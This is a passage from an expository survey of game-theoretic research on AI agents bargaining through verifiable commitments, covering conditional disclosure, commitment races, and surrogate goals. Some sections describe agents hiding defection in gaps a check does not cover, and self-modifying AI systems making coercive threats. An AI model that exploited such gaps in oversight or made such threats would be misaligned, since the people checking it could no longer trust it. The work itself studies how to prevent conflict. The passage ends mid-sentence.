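At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of the behavioural version, where they cycled without settling, with mutual cooperation about 20% of the time. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency, because any weaker signal left some probability that the other program was one like DefectBot.

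Like the population results in the previous section, these thresholds depend on the assumption that certain short proofs don't exist. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperative equilibria also appeared in separate ranges of low transparency. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always supports at least as much cooperation.

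The fixed list of eight programs is a more serious limitation. Changing one symbol in DupocBot's code can make it defect even after it finds a proof of cooperation, and a signal based on code similarity would barely change. Agents that could write such programs might need much more transparency than the table suggests, or might be unable to cooperate at all.

### Random errors and gaps that an agent can exploit

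Small imperfections in a check do limited damage when the inspected agent can't control them. In the trust game, an error rate or a cost of 0.01 lowers Alice's payoff by only 0.02, as long as the agents reach the equilibrium with trust. If the agent can choose where the check fails, even a small gap may remove the entire gain. Bob can hide his betrayals in random draws that Alice can't predict, and a program can defect on inputs that nobody tests. When the errors in a similarity signal follow a bell curve, Alice can make her change too small to distinguish from them. A check with a known error rate of several percent may therefore be safer to rely on than a more accurate one if the counterpart can find where the more accurate one fails.

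The effect of an imperfect check also depends on the type of gain. An equal split in the demand game was already stable without any check, so an imperfect one doesn't undermine it. A commitment to 60 also remains stable if Bob expects it, but if he doesn't, Alice needs a report that he will take seriously. In the trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is stable only because of the check, and it stops being stable if agents can betray each other without changing what the check reveals.

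## What can verified commitments do about private information?

In the games so far, Alice and Bob knew each other's payoffs. Real negotiators usually know less. A seller knows the lowest price it would accept (its reservation price), and a government knows how strong its army is, but the other side can't observe these facts. Economists call them private information. Private information can make bargaining fail even when both sides are rational and a deal would benefit both, and verifying a commitment doesn't necessarily reveal that information.

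### Why a rational offer can end in a fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational leaders ever fight, since war destroys value they could have divided. In his example, two sides are dividing $100 and can instead fight for it. Each has an even chance of winning the whole sum but pays $20 to fight, so fighting is worth $30 on average. Both would therefore rather accept any split that gives each side at least $31 than fight. Fearon gave two main reasons why they might still fight. They may be unable to commit to a deal, which is the problem verified commitments address directly, or they may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it.

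To see how the second reason works, suppose Alice and Bob dispute territory worth 100 points. If they fight, each loses 10 points and the winner takes the territory. Bob is either weak, with a 40% chance of winning, or strong, with an 80% chance. Bob knows which he is, but Alice knows only that there is a 20% chance he is strong. She makes one offer, in whole points, and they fight if he refuses it.

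| | Bob is weak | Bob is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's average payoff from fighting | 30 | 70 |
| Alice's average payoff from fighting | 50 | 10 |
| Lowest offer that Bob accepts | 31 | 71 |

An offer of 71 avoids a fight and leaves Alice 29. An offer of 31 leaves her 69 if Bob is weak and leads to a fight if he is strong, for an average of 0.8 × 69 + 0.2 × 10 = 57.2. She therefore offers 31, and one time in five they fight, although both would then have preferred a split of 71 for Bob and 29 for her. The risk is still rational for Alice, because the low offer gives her more on average whenever the chance that Bob is strong is below about 68%.

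Bob can't solve the problem by telling her that he is strong. If she offered 71 to anyone who said so, a weak Bob would say it too. Fearon studied a similar model, in which one side is unsure of the other's cost of fighting. He proved that such talk changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as the side making the demand doesn't randomise. He saw the same problem in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but German leaders had expected some bluster and discounted the warning. Mobilising troops is more convincing, because a state reluctant to fight would avoid it, but mobilising also makes war more likely.

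### Why a verified threat doesn't reveal strength

Suppose Bob instead binds himself to refuse anything below 71, and Alice verifies that he is bound. If only a strong Bob did this, she would pay. But a weak Bob would then do the same, to get 71 instead of 31. If Bob makes the commitment whether he is weak or strong, Alice learns nothing about his strength by verifying it. Paying him leaves her 29, while fighting brings her 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 on average, so she fights. A weak Bob could bluff only some of the time, but there would still be some fights.

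She needs evidence of his strength. If Bob could let her inspectors count his troops, a strong Bob would do so, because he would get 71 instead of the 70 he expects from fighting. Alice would then conclude that a Bob who refuses inspection is weak and offer him 31, so the fights would stop without any commitment. This is a simple case of what economists call unravelling, in which agents with the most favourable facts disclose them, and others infer that those who stay silent have less favourable ones.

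However, inspection may reveal more than strength. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives an example, adapted from earlier work on war, in which one country also has a weak point at one of two locations, and inspectors who assess its army will learn which. Suppose that if Alice attacks Bob's weak point, she gains 10 points and he loses 15, but if she attacks the wrong location, she loses 20. She won't attack without knowing which location is weak, since she would lose 5 on average. If a strong Bob admits her inspectors, she offers him 71 and then attacks, which leaves him with 56. He would rather refuse inspection and fight, which gets him 70.

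Japan faced a similar choice before its war with Russia in 1904. Fearon recounts that Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced that its forces were good. Explaining how Japan planned to win might have persuaded Russia, but would have made the plan less likely to work.

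Disclosure can also weaken an agent's bargaining position. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which a party that learns everything about its counterpart offers just enough to keep the counterpart from walking away. In these cases, being able to disclose evidence voluntarily can, in some equilibria, leave the counterpart worse off than having no evidence to disclose.

### Disclosing only to an agent that is bound

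A strong Bob would show Alice everything if he knew that she was bound not to misuse it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give agents a device that does this. It extends the conditional commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues by fixing two things: what its owner will do and to whom its owner will disclose private information. Both depend on which devices the others have submitted. Bob's device might contain these rules:

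- If Alice has submitted the agreed device, disclose my strength and weak point to her, and carry out my part of the agreed plan.
- Otherwise, disclose nothing and punish her.

Under the agreed plan, Alice might offer 31 to a weak Bob and 71 to a strong one, and never attack the weak point. Her device carries out the plan if Bob has submitted the device he agreed to, and punishes him otherwise.

The theory describes each agent's private information as its type, drawn from probabilities that everyone knows. An agent learns its own type before it chooses a device. Four definitions determine which payoffs can be stable:

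- Payoffs are feasible if some joint plan μ, which may depend on everyone's type and on a shared random signal, produces them on average.
- Payoffs are interim individually rational if the others have a punishment that leaves no type of the punished agent better off than under the plan. "Interim" means that the agent knows its own type but not the others'.
- A plan is incentive compatible if no type would gain by having the plan treat it as another type.
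- A plan is ex post efficient if, given the actual types, no other plan would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

For Bob, let x(t) be the average payoff of type t under the plan, and let τ be Alice's punishment, which may depend on her own type but not on his. Taking averages over her possible types, the second condition is

x(t) ≥ max over his actions a of E[u(t, a, τ)] for every t.

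The third condition is

x(t) ≥ E[u(t, μ(s))] for every t and s,

where μ(s) is what the plan prescribes when it treats him as type s.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem that extends the complete-information result to agents with private information. A set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and interim individually rational; it need not be incentive compatible. When everyone submits the agreed devices, all disclose their true types and can follow the plan. If one agent submits anything else, the others disclose their types only to one another, so that they can coordinate the punishment. The deviator must respond without knowing their types, and so gets no more than under the plan.

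In the example, Alice's harshest punishment is to offer nothing and attack one location at random. This leaves a weak Bob 22.5 on average and a strong Bob 62.5. Bob's harshest punishment is to refuse every offer, which leaves Alice 42. The plan gives a weak Bob 31, a strong Bob 71, and Alice an average of 0.8 × 69 + 0.2 × 29 = 61, so nobody gains by deviating. The fights stop, and Alice gains 3.8 points on average compared with bargaining without Bob's private information.

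A weak Bob would still like to appear strong, but he can't claim to be, because the theorem assumes that disclosure is truthful. He can only reveal that he is weak or disclose nothing, and Alice's device punishes him if he discloses nothing. The theorem also assumes that the devices bind the agents, and that each agent can disclose either its exact type or nothing.

### What earlier results let agents condition on

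*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extends conditional commitments to agents with private information. Its commitment devices can respond to one another but can't verify that information, so the equilibrium payoffs are those that are incentive compatible as well as feasible and interim individually rational.

This last condition makes peace impossible in the example. If Alice and Bob never fight, Bob must get the same share whether he is strong or weak, because otherwise a weak Bob would pose as a strong one. But a strong Bob would need at least 62.5, and Alice needs 42, which leaves at most 58 for him. If fighting reduced each side's payoff by 20 points instead of 10, a share of 61 would work, and they could keep the peace without disclosing anything. So conditional disclosure is most useful when the hidden fact matters a lot compared with the losses from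 fighting. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, it would also help in the standard model of a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that efficiency and incentive compatibility can conflict in that model.

In *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2012) let agents write any contract that a formal language can express. A contract can make an agent's action depend on the full text of the other contracts, encoded as numbers. In a 2009 draft, they compared such contracts to Pennsylvania's tax law, which exempts residents of states that have a reciprocal agreement. They found that, under private information, these contracts support fewer outcomes than a central designer could.

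DiGiovanni and Clifton trace the restriction to unconditional disclosure. The contracts can disclose agents' types and punish agents that don't disclose theirs, but by then the punisher has already exposed its own type. In the example, if Bob disclosed unconditionally, Alice would see his weak point even when he had to punish her. She could attack it during the fight and get 52 instead of 42, which would weaken his threat.

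| Result | What actions can depend on | Who learns an agent's type | Which payoffs can be stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forges | The others' devices | Nobody can verify it | Feasible, interim individually rational and incentive compatible |
| Peters and Szentes | The text of the others' contracts | Everyone, if the contract discloses it | Fewer than a central designer could support |
| DiGiovanni and Clifton | The others' devices and the types they disclose | Only agents with the agreed devices | Feasible and interim individually rational |

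Agents may withhold private information even when it doesn't reveal a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss an auction in which two firms both pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins. Each firm's valuation s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its valuation and each bids s²/2, for an average profit of s²/2. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the higher valuation could win with a tiny bid while the other bids nothing. A firm with valuation s would then average almost s², nearly twice as much.

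### A program that discloses conditionally

Like CliqueBot, the devices in the theorem accept only an exact match. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore built a more flexible program, ϵGroundedFairSIRBot, by extending Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot. "SIR" stands for "strategic information revelation".

Each time the program is called, it either chooses an action or decides whether to disclose its private information. When choosing an action, it usually simulates the other program's disclosure decision and then that program's action. It follows the plan if the other program discloses and follows the plan, and punishes otherwise. When deciding whether to disclose, it discloses unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it discloses only if the other program discloses in return and either follows the plan or carries out a punishment that is due.

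The simulations end because all copies at the same depth read the same random numbers, and two low numbers in a row make them stop together. A program can't infer its depth from the numbers, so it can't detect that it is being simulated.

Because the program sometimes cooperates without a full check, a deviator may profit slightly. If ū is the highest payoff in the game, no agent can gain more than

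δ = ū((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

by switching to another program. In the example, ū is 110, for an Alice who gets the whole territory and attacks successfully. The bound is then about 26 points when ε is 0.1, and about 2 when ε is 0.01. But two low numbers in a row take 110 levels on average in the first case and 10,100 in the second, and the number of calls can double at every level. The proof guarantees that the program stops, but not that it stops within a useful time.

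Another difficulty is that Alice may be able to read Bob's private information directly from the code he shares. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy code separate from the private data. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the devices allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. Cryptographic proofs that reveal a property but not the underlying data could avoid part of the problem, because if Bob can prove his strength without revealing anything else, he doesn't need conditional disclosure.

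### Facts that agents can't verify, and deals they can't agree on

None of this works for information an agent can't prove. Inspectors can count troops, but they can't easily measure how much a government values a province or what losses it would accept. A reservation price is often similarly hard to verify. Fearon found that leaders in a crisis very often revised their view of an adversary's willingness to fight after it took a tough stance, but he knew of no clear case in which they took the stance as a sign that its army was stronger than they had thought. The private information that matters most in a dispute may therefore be the hardest to verify. An AI agent's reservation price might be written in its instructions, which a counterpart could in principle inspect, but the agent's owner could write misleading instructions or change them later. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither current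 AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency their theorem assumes, and present it as an ideal standard.

The theorem also shows only that efficient equilibria exist. Alice prefers the plan that gives Bob 31 if he is weak and 71 if he is strong. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead consider a plan that gives the informed country a share equal to its chance of winning, which here is 40 for a weak Bob and 80 for a strong one. Both plans are stable and avoid every fight, but Alice gets less on average under the second than she did without disclosure.

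| | Weak Bob | Strong Bob | Alice's average | When they fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 31 | 70 | 57.2 | If Bob is strong |
| Agreed plan of 31 or 71 | 31 | 71 | 61 | Never |
| Agreed plan of 40 or 80 | 40 | 80 | 52 | Never |
| Each submits a device for a different plan | 22.5 | 62.5 | 37 | Always |

In the last row, Alice submits the device for her preferred plan and Bob submits the device for his. As with mismatched programs in the demand game, each side punishes the other, and both do worse than they would without the devices.

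## Why can agents that verify each other's commitments still end in conflict?

In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, described a clash that accurate verification doesn't prevent. Two AI systems are bargaining over a resource. Each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it, and each can verify what the other has done, but only after a delay. Both bind their successors before either check is complete. By the time each learns that the other can't back down, it can't back down either. This can happen even if neither side has private information.

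### Committing before the check is complete

Faster checks may not prevent conflict, because each agent can gain by committing early. Suppose Alice and Bob each plan to commit to demanding 60 at a random moment within an hour, but to demand 40 if they see that the other has already committed. Both commit to 60 in 19% of cases if a check takes six minutes, and in about 3% if it takes one minute. But neither agent has a reason to keep to a random time. If Bob does and a check takes six minutes, Alice averages 40 points by committing halfway through the hour and 54 by committing at once. Bob can make the same calculation, and if both commit at the start, neither can see the other's commitment in time, even if a check takes only one second.

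The agents are then back in the demand game. In its mixed equilibrium, each agent demands 60 a third of the time, so they clash one time in nine and lose about 11 of the 100 points on average. They lose about 9 more because they sometimes both demand 40 and leave 20 points unclaimed. Each agent averages 40, the same as it would get by letting the other commit to 60 first.

### Commitments that may not hold

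Crawford gave the first formal analysis of such clashes in 1982, long before anyone applied the idea to AI, and Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reproduced Crawford's result in a slightly simpler model. Two players announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player learns its cost of backing down. With probability q, this cost exceeds the whole sum at stake, so the player is bound. Otherwise, backing down is free. Each player then sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. For any q between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which both players are bound to incompatible demands, and so get nothing, with probability q². If q is below 1/2, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

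It may seem odd that conflict is unavoidable when commitments are likely to fail. The reason is easiest to see in a variant, also in Dutta's paper, where both players learn both costs after making their demands. Suppose Alice and Bob would each demand 50, and q is 0.3. If Alice demands 99 instead, there is a 21% chance that she is bound and Bob isn't, and he then accepts 1 point because the alternative is nothing. There is a 70% chance that she isn't bound, and she can then drop her demand for free and take the 50 he offered. She gets nothing only if both are bound, which happens 9% of the time. She therefore averages at least

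0.21 × 99 + 0.7 × 50 ≈ 56,

so the equal split isn't stable. If q were 0.6, this guaranteed average would be only about 44, and the equal split could be stable. An attempt at commitment is tempting when it probably won't bind the player who makes it, because a failed attempt costs nothing.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, studied players who can attempt a binding commitment at a small cost. They repeatedly removed strategies that do worse than some other strategy whatever the opponent does. If attempts never fail, three outcomes survive: one player takes everything, the other player takes everything, or there is a high probability of conflict. If each attempt succeeds with probability q below 1, the only surviving outcome is that both players try to claim everything and end in conflict with probability q², which is 81% when attempts succeed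 90% of the time.

Suppose that Alice tries to commit to claiming all 100 points, with a 90% chance of success, and that the two split the points equally if neither is bound. If Bob doesn't try to commit, he gets 50 points when her attempt fails and nothing when it succeeds, for an average of 5. If he makes the same attempt, with the same chance of success, he gets 100 points in the 9% of cases where only he is bound, 50 in the 1% where neither is, and nothing otherwise, for an average of 9.5. He should therefore try if making the attempt loses him less than 4.5 points. If Alice's attempt could not fail, Bob would gain nothing by trying and would be better off keeping those points.

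Other models give less pessimistic results. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* points out that Ellingsen and Miettinen let players attempt commitments only before negotiations begin. Dutta objects that they fix the probability of success in advance, although a greedier demand should be less likely to succeed because it gives the other side less reason to concede. When costs can take any value in a range and both sides learn them almost exactly before deciding whether to concede, this effect can eliminate disagreement. It does so if both players face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are common enough. In Dutta's 2024 model, bargainers who are familiar with each other also agree at once.

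Dutta had in mind politicians who lose support when they back down, and who can weigh that loss against what the other side offers. An AI agent whose code prevents it from backing down is closer to Ellingsen and Miettinen's assumption, since whether its commitment holds does not depend on how much it demands. But if Alice and Bob could be certain that commitments never fail, Ellingsen and Miettinen's model would again allow outcomes in which one side gives way.

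### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that advanced AI systems might face pressure to commit before they have thought enough. He considered agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat when giving in is better for it, and makes threats when it expects others to give in. An agent that commits first can therefore have great control over those that commit later. As a group, the agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing early.

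Kokotajlo's sense of "first" depends on what each agent has learned about the other by the time it makes its own choice, not on clock time. A commitment Alice made years ago has no influence on Bob if he has never heard of it.

Agents can end up in conflict this way even when they are trying to be fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about commitment races and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. When they meet years later, they are locked into war.

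The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both recommend an equal split in the demand game. But suppose Alice values all 100 units and Bob has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution still gives each of them 50, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Alice about 67 and Bob about 33, so that each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If Alice follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and Bob follows Nash, she demands 67 and he demands 50. Each then treats the other as a bully and carries out the punishment it committed to, even though each has verified the other's commitment.

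Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may not foresee this, because the pressure to commit early makes them do so before they are wise enough to choose well. He also argues that AI agents might make brutal threats or fight costly wars even if people rarely do, because software can adopt a devastating commitment by changing its code, its commitments may be easier to believe, and concern for reputation may restrain it less. He adds that people do fight, especially under anarchy. He isn't certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, and he gives no formal model of how an agent weighs the gain from committing early against what it could learn by waiting.

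### What an agent loses by looking first

DiGiovanni's June 2026 model covers this choice. Each agent eventually commits to a program, which uses information about the other agent's program to determine what to demand and what to do if there is no deal. The programs bargain after T, the first time when both agents know exactly which program the other has committed to. If their demands are incompatible, each agent does what its program specifies for that case, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict.

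Before T, an agent can do three kinds of things:

- It can commit to a program, or to limits on the program it will choose later.
- It can open or close an information channel, such as a server both sides trust, through which it learns about the other's commitments.
- It can prepare, for example by thinking about strategy or developing better ways to commit.

DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information, so neither lies nor hidden facts can explain a conflict in this model. By time T, each agent knows the other's program but has also fixed its own.

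An agent may even want to close its information channel. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet bind herself to it. In the meantime, Bob would bind himself to a high demand only if he expected this to influence her. She may therefore show him that she can't learn of his commitment, then reopen the channel once she can make her own. This is risky because Bob may do the same.

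In August 2026, DiGiovanni explained more precisely why an agent might commit without first reading the other agent's program. Suppose Bob can read Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own. Reading it would let him avoid a conflict. But Alice can write her program to demand more if Bob has read it, since an agent that reads first probably intends to adapt to what it finds.

In the demand game, suppose Alice's program demands 60 points from anyone who has looked. If Bob looks, the best he can do is demand 40, which he is sure to get. Let p be the probability that her program demands only 40 from a counterpart that hasn't looked. If Bob commits to 60 without looking, he averages 60p, which is more than 40 if p is above 2/3. If Alice reasons in the same way and both think the other is 70% likely to concede, each expects an average of 42 from committing to 60 without looking,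 so both do it and get nothing.

This calculation assumes that Bob is sure Alice will penalise him for looking. If she treats both cases alike, he can look, take 60 if she is bound to 40, and take 40 if she is bound to 60. Looking is then never worse than committing blind. More generally, let r be the probability that a program which would concede to a blind counterpart demands 60 from one that has looked. Looking is worth 40 + 20p(1 − r) on average, so Bob prefers to commit blind to 60 only if

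p > 2/(2 + r).

| Chance that a conceding program penalises looking (r) | How likely Alice must be to concede before Bob commits blind |
|---|---|
| 0 | He always does at least as well by looking |
| 0.25 | More than 89% |
| 0.5 | More than 80% |
| 0.75 | More than 73% |
| 1 | More than 67% |

To prefer committing blind, Bob must therefore think that Alice will probably concede to an agent that hasn't looked and may well penalise one that has. These beliefs are compatible, since a cautious Alice might demand 40 from a blind Bob to avoid a clash, but safely demand 60 from a Bob who will adapt. However, the model doesn't show what probabilities Bob should assign. DiGiovanni claims only that Bob might prefer to commit blind, depending on his beliefs, values and attitude to risk.

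Alice also has to know whether Bob has looked. DiGiovanni notes that if her program can't respond to this, she can watch the server and lock in a high demand once Bob has accessed it. If Bob could look undetected, and his program didn't reveal that he had adapted it, she couldn't penalise him. Agents' willingness to use a verification system could therefore depend partly on whether it records who has checked which commitment, and when.

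### Programs that yield when demands clash

Bob could instead commit blind to a program that first demands 60 and lowers its demand to 40 if the two demands clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk considered this remedy for its own example and concluded that it might fail. If Alice can see that Bob's program yields, she has a reason to make a high demand. DiGiovanni's model includes a simple program that would exploit Bob this way. It demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually accept, and otherwise accepts no less than half.

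Suppose each agent chooses between a program that yields and one that always demands 60. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Bob's program yields | Bob's program stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's program yields | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| Alice's program stands firm | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

These payoffs are the same as in the original choice between demanding 40 and demanding 60. Allowing programs to yield only moves the problem from choosing a demand to choosing a program, and two firm programs still end in conflict.

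Better programs can reduce the risk. Suppose two yielding programs recognise each other and settle on 50 each, but each still accepts 40 when facing a firm program. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent then chooses the firm program with probability 1/5, so they clash one time in 25 instead of one in nine, and each averages 48 points. Agents still have a reason to stand firm, because a firm program earns 60 against a yielding one, where a yielding program would earn 50.

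The argument against yielding applies only when a program's response to a clash gives the counterpart a reason to demand more. Safe Pareto improvements are designed to avoid creating that reason. DiGiovanni therefore warns against explaining Bob's choice by saying that he doesn't want to be exploited or to move second. Such explanations don't show which responses would leave him worse off.

### Agents that reason alike

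Alice and Bob might avoid a clash without looking or yielding if they reason the same way. Bob could then treat his own choice as strong evidence of hers, as in Rapoport's argument for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both will make the same demand, the best demand is 50. One objection to DiGiovanni's argument is that all sufficiently capable agents will come to use the same decision procedure and so settle on a fair demand.

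DiGiovanni replies that two agents can accept the same theory of rational choice and still decide differently. They may describe the problem differently, have different evidence when they commit, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts where exact reasoning is too hard. Kokotajlo's two AI systems show how this could happen, since both wanted to resist bullying but defined it differently.

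This reply shows that similarity doesn't guarantee a deal, but even a modest chance of similarity could make conflict less likely. Suppose Bob thinks there is a probability s that Alice will make the same demand as he does, and that otherwise she will concede. A demand of 50 always succeeds. A demand of 60 succeeds only if she concedes, so it averages 60(1 − s), which is less than 50 if s is above 1/6. If Alice would concede so much that Bob could demand 90, s would have to be above 4/9 for 50 to be the better demand. The calculation applies only to agents that treat their own choice as evidence about the other's. An agent that considers only what its choice causes would ignore the similarity.

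### Whether to expect an equilibrium

DiGiovanni considers dropping the assumption of Nash equilibrium one of the most important starting points for a theory of AI bargaining. Agents that commit without knowing what their counterpart will do can't be sure of choosing the best reply. He argues that they may also have a reason not to find out, because what they learn could leave them in a worse equilibrium.

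Rationality alone doesn't prevent conflict. In the demand game, each of the three demands is the best reply to some expectation about the other agent's demand, and that expectation is reasonable if the other agent might hold an expectation that justifies its demand. Rational agents could therefore make any of the nine pairs of demands, three of which clash. More generally, the economist David Pearce wrote in 1984 that players' expectations may be mismatched when several strategies are reasonable.

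Rational agents can end in conflict even in equilibrium, however. Clashes occur in the mixed equilibrium of the demand game and in the equilibria of Crawford's model. Ellingsen and Miettinen reached their result by removing bad strategies, so it doesn't even require the players to have correct beliefs about each other's strategies. Dropping the equilibrium assumption changes how often one should expect conflict. If Alice and Bob each think the other has a 60% chance of demanding 40 and a 40% chance of demanding 60, both demand 40 and never clash. If each instead thinks the other has a 70% chance of demanding 40, both demand 60 and always clash. In the mixed equilibrium, where both beliefs are exactly right, they clash one time in nine.

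Defenders of equilibrium can reply that agents learn about each other from past behaviour. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer proved that players in a long repeated game come close to an equilibrium, as long as their initial beliefs don't rule out what actually happens. DiGiovanni answers that past behaviour may be weak evidence about the current deal. Bob based his earlier choices on beliefs he has since revised, perhaps when the stakes were lower or institutions were stronger, and it isn't clear how Alice should extrapolate from those choices.

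Rational agents might also be able to predict each other by asking what they would do themselves. DiGiovanni thinks it more likely that rational agents fall into several clusters, and that this method is accurate only within a cluster. He gives no data on how large the clusters would be. If most AI agents came from a few developers and had similar training, many of the agents they bargained with might belong to their own cluster.

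The third objection is that people in practice behave as equilibrium theory predicts. DiGiovanni replies that people routinely depart from it, even in games much simpler than a choice among conditional commitments. An experiment in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) partly supports both sides. Pairs of people divided 12 euros. In one version, both people began by simultaneously choosing a minimum share that the computer would enforce. They then saw each other's commitments, and one of them, the proposer, made an offer. If they reached no deal, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

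Any two commitments that add up to 12 euros are an equilibrium of this game, provided the proposer claims at least 2. But if the proposer is even slightly unsure what the responder will do, the proposer does best to adapt to the responder's commitment instead of making one. The responder should then claim 10. In practice, both sides tended to commit to about half. By the late rounds they lost almost no money to failed deals, while failures remained common in a version without commitments.

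So people who committed blind learned to avoid clashes by settling on one of the many equilibria, though not the lopsided one that the stricter analysis predicted. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results. The participants never met the same partner twice, but they could learn what to expect because they played the same simple game repeatedly with people from the same pool.

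Equilibrium is therefore a reasonable forecast for AI agents that make many similar deals and share a standard for dividing the gains. DiGiovanni's criticism is stronger when agents with unfamiliar programs meet for the first time and the stakes are high. In that case, one clash in nine is not a reliable estimate of the risk, which could be much lower or higher depending on what the agents believe when they commit.

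## Can conditional commitments limit the loss when demands clash?

Alice and Bob could keep their demands and change only what happens if those demands are incompatible. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 100 points. If they fight, each loses 40 points and Alice has a 70% chance of winning, so fighting is worth an average of 30 points to Alice and −10 to Bob. They could commit in advance to settle any failed negotiation by a lottery that gives Alice a 70% chance of getting the territory. Failure would then be worth an average of 70 points to Alice and 30 to Bob.

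The lottery is a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. It is safe if this holds whatever strategies the parties would otherwise have used, so nobody has to predict how the bargaining would have gone. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, state the definition for program games. Let p be the programs the players would have submitted, and let f be a rule that turns each program into a new one. Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if

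Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every player i and every p,

and at least one player does strictly better for some p.

The idea comes from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), which studies players who send representatives to play a game for them. The players trust their representatives' skill but can't say how they will play, or even how likely each outcome is. But the players can jointly tell the representatives to ignore some actions and to value outcomes differently. For instance, Alice and Bob could forbid their representatives to send an army, and tell them to treat a lottery after a clash as being as bad as war. If the representatives play the new game just as they would have played the old one, they clash equally often, but each clash leads to a lottery instead of a war.

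### Surrogate goals and simulated conflict

A surrogate goal changes what an agent can be threatened with. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) traces the idea to Baumann in 2017. Suppose Bob threatens to destroy Alice's data centre unless her AI agent pays him 30 points. If he did, she would lose 100 points and he would lose 10. Alice gives her agent a new goal of stopping Bob from burning 5 points of his own money. She makes the agent care about this as much as about the data centre, so it responds to a threat to burn the money as it would to a threat to destroy the data centre. If it pays 70% of the time, the payoffs are as follows, with Alice's first.

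| | Bob threatens the data centre | Bob threatens to burn his money |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays (70%) | −30, 30 | −30, 30 |
| The agent refuses (30%) | −100, −10 | 0, −5 |
| Average | −51, 18 | −21, 19.5 |

Bob prefers to threaten his own money because he loses less by carrying out that threat, and Alice loses only what her agent pays. A commitment never to give in to threats would also protect Alice, but it would leave Bob worse off. Alice doesn't have to work out how strong her bargaining position is, because her agent gives in as often as it would have anyway.

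The new goal has to be credible. If Bob expected the agent to pay only half the time when he threatened his own money, that threat would earn him 12.5 points on average, and he would go back to threatening the data centre. With these numbers, he switches to threatening his money only if he expects the agent to pay at least 66% of the time. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests making an agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one, to compensate a threatener for the risk that the agent will ignore the new kind of threat.

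In a simulated conflict, the agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The lottery over the territory is a simple version. It works only if both sides know the odds of winning a war, and private information about military strength can prevent this. The Center mentions single combat between champions as a possible historical precedent.

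Neither method requires the agents to agree on what is fair. Kokotajlo's two AI systems each regard the other as a bully, but they can go on disagreeing about the division and still both prefer a simulated war to a real one. The Center adds that an attempt to reduce conflict could backfire if it changed the agents' demands, since higher demands would make clashes more likely and lower ones would make an agent easier to exploit.

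But the agents do have to agree on which improvement to use. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, give the example of one side that accepts only a lottery with the odds of the war, while the other accepts only a lottery with equal odds. In the territorial dispute above, the payoffs after a failed negotiation would be:

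| | Bob accepts only the war's odds | Bob accepts only equal odds |
|---|---|---|
| Alice accepts only the war's odds | 70, 30 | 30, −10 |
| Alice accepts only equal odds | 30, −10 | 50, 50 |

Both lotteries are better than war for both sides, but Alice prefers one and Bob prefers the other. If each insists on their preferred lottery, they go to war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. It has the same structure as the clash of demands that the lottery was meant to make harmless.

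### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues found a partial solution that each agent can adopt on its own. They assume only that each agent submits the program that is best given its beliefs about the other's program. Those beliefs may be wrong, so the agents may not reach a Nash equilibrium.

Their starting point is the renegotiation program, which contains a default program, meaning the one its owner would otherwise have submitted. Alice's renegotiation program works like this:

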